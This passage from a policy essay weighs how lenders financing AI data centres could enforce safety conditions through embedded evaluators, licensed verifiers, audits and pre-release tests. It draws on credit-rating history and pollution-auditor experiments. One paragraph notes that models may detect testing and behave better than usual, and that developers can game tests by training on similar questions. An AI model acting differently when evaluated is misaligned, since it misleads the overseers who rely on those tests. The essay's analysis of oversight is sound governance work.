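Tying a loan to evaluators' findings would also give the developer a reason to limit their access. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything, and they see a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a developer as the natural step after voluntary publication. Anthropic currently lets METR in voluntarily, and the worst that can follow is an embarrassing report. If METR's finding could hold up a $2.2 billion loan instalment, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to narrow what METR sees. Bank supervisors don't face this problem, because the law gives them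 access whether or not the bank liked their last report. A loan condition that relied on embedded evaluators would probably need a similar law, or at least access rights that the developer couldn't reduce while the debt was outstanding.

### What happens when the developer pays the judge?

Under another plan, governments would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety goals set by the state. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. According to Weil, a California bill that would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed this year.

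A lender would find a certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO) convenient, since it is a specialist's official-looking answer to whether the condition has been met. Under most IVO proposals, though, the developer would choose and pay the verifier. Weil compares this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Until about 1970, investors paid rating agencies for their ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and those companies could take their business to a more generous rival. Agencies made the change at different times, so researchers could measure its effect. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared ratings of the same bonds by Moody's, which was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, and S&P, which still charged investors. S&P's ratings were lower until it switched to charging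 issuers in 1974, after which they rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds where S&P had the most to gain, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

By the 2000s, the rating agencies were earning large fees from securities built out of mortgages and other debts. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which were among the more complicated of these securities. They found that a leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger part of the deal than its own model supported. The deals that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

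Fees were only part of the cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, so even an honest agency using them would have made many of the same mistakes. But a bad model alone doesn't easily explain Griffin and Tang's result, because the agency departed from its model in the client's favour.

Ordinary company bonds performed much better, although their issuers also paid for the ratings. One likely reason is that thousands of companies sell bonds, so an agency could offend one without losing much income, whereas a small number of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage business in this respect. A verifier that earned its income equally from five developers would lose a fifth of it if one left.

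A test can be reliable even when the company being tested pays for it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical goods, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might burn, so they want the certificate to be accurate. But many of the people a frontier model might hurt will never have bought anything from its developer.

The better remedy is for someone other than the company being assessed to choose the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.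 After the financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider a similar system for assigning rating agencies, but the commission never adopted one.

Data centre lenders could choose the safety assessor without a law requiring it. They already choose the technical adviser who inspects a building, even when the borrower pays. Choosing the assessor too would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient one. It wouldn't make the assessor strict, because lenders who want to close a deal also want the developer to pass. An insurer with its own capital at stake would have more reason to want an accurate assessment, at least for losses it would have to pay.

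Refusing payment from developers makes an assessor more independent, but not fully so. METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they assess, but they depend on them for access, and OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may enter. The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A contract would need to exclude any assessor in merger talks with the developer it is assessing.

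### One model, two kinds of condition

Suppose a developer has promised to have strong security against theft and filters that block dangerous answers before it trains any model capable of substantial help with a biological weapon. In March, a model in training crosses that threshold, but the safeguards aren't ready until June. The developer releases the model in July, with all the safeguards in place.

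A lender's condition could require a process, such as an annual audit of whether the developer followed its policy, or a result, such as a pass in an independent pre-release test of whether users can get dangerous help from the model.

| Month | With an annual audit | With a test before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March: the model crosses the threshold | The developer breaks its promise, but no audit is due | No test is due |
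| June: the safeguards are ready | No audit is due | No test is due |
| July: the developer releases the model | No audit is due | The model passes |
| December: the auditor arrives | The auditor reports the breach, nine months late | No test is due |

The test misses the breach because nothing is left to find by July. For three months, a thief or a careless employee could have reached a dangerous model that lacked the promised protection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch.

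The audit catches the breach only if the developer has admitted to crossing the threshold, and a developer can easily avoid admitting it without lying. It might postpone the test that would reveal the model's abilities, or read an uncertain result in its own favour. The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard this is to judge. Anthropic may well have been sincere, since, according to Brinsa, it thought its central estimate of the speed-up was more likely too high than too low. An auditor would struggle to call that a breach. A less sincere developer could also amend its policy in February, a month before the model crossed the threshold, and pass the December audit with its paperwork in order.

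Audits can also give the wrong result. Suppose the developer had kept the model on an isolated network, where nobody could steal it, from March to June, but had forgotten to file a form that its policy required. It would fail the audit, while a developer with a vaguer policy and worse security would pass.

A developer can game a safety test by training its model on similar questions. To make this harder, Anthropic lets outside evaluators use its models without storing what they type, according to the Future of Life Institute. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual, so a developer could get a misleading pass without trying to.

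An honest pass also proves less than it seems to. If evaluators try 300 attacks on the filters and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since:

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Filters that let through one attack in a hundred would still block all 300 attempts about 5% of the time. If 100,000 users each later tried a similar attack, around 1,000 would succeed.

A strict test has the opposite problem, because it will fail some safe models. Suppose evaluators test 20 models, one of which is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. On average it will produce 0.9 correct failures and 1.9 false alarms, so about two failures in three will be mistakes. Each false alarm could delay billions of dollars in loans to the developer of a safe model. A second test would remove many false alarms, but only if it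 didn't share the first one's faults.

In this example, a better condition would take effect when the model crossed the threshold. The developer would have to tell its lenders within a few days, and an evaluator already inside the company would check whether the safeguards were working. Lenders could withhold new money until the safeguards worked. This condition would have exposed the problem in March. Charnock and colleagues recommend much the same timing, with continuous assessment and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or important change.

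It still relies on someone noticing the crossing. An evaluator who can run tests during training might notice one that an evaluator who has to ask OpenAI for each additional piece of access would miss. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but in this example a three-month delay would mean that lenders heard the news after the danger had passed. Telling the lenders privately would avoid this.

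### Would lenders have too much power?

Whether a model is too dangerous to build is a public question, and banks have no public mandate to answer it. Lenders negotiate in private, can waive a condition for a fee, and have no duty to the people a model might harm. They also have other business with developers. Morgan Stanley, for example, helped arrange Anthropic's October chip financing and sell Anthropic's shares, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging whether the company should slow down.

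Lenders can leave this decision to the law, as is usually suggested, only if the law gives an answer they can look up, the way they look up a building on a flood map. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly don't give such an answer, because they leave the developer to decide what its safeguards should achieve. If a contract asked for more than the developer had promised, the assessor would have to decide how much more. A few small, unelected nonprofits doing these assessments could end up with more influence over frontier AI than the banks that hired them.

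Lenders could also impose a heavier penalty than the legislature chose. Even a three-month delay to one instalment of Anthropic's first chip loan could cost the company about $15 million in extra interest, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The state would also have to prove its case in court, whereas lenders could withhold the money before the dispute was resolved.

Today, though, the developer decides privately whether it has met a safety condition, and its investors mostly reward speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord six AI companies signed in September calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". A lender that enforced a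 published standard and gave its reasons would make the decision somewhat less private.

The objection is therefore serious when a contract lets lenders or their assessor decide what counts as safe enough, but much weaker when a public body decides and the lender only acts on its finding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers report to the federal government. Under either proposal, a lender could ask for a document the state already required, and a developer that disagreed with the document could challenge the state instead of its bank.
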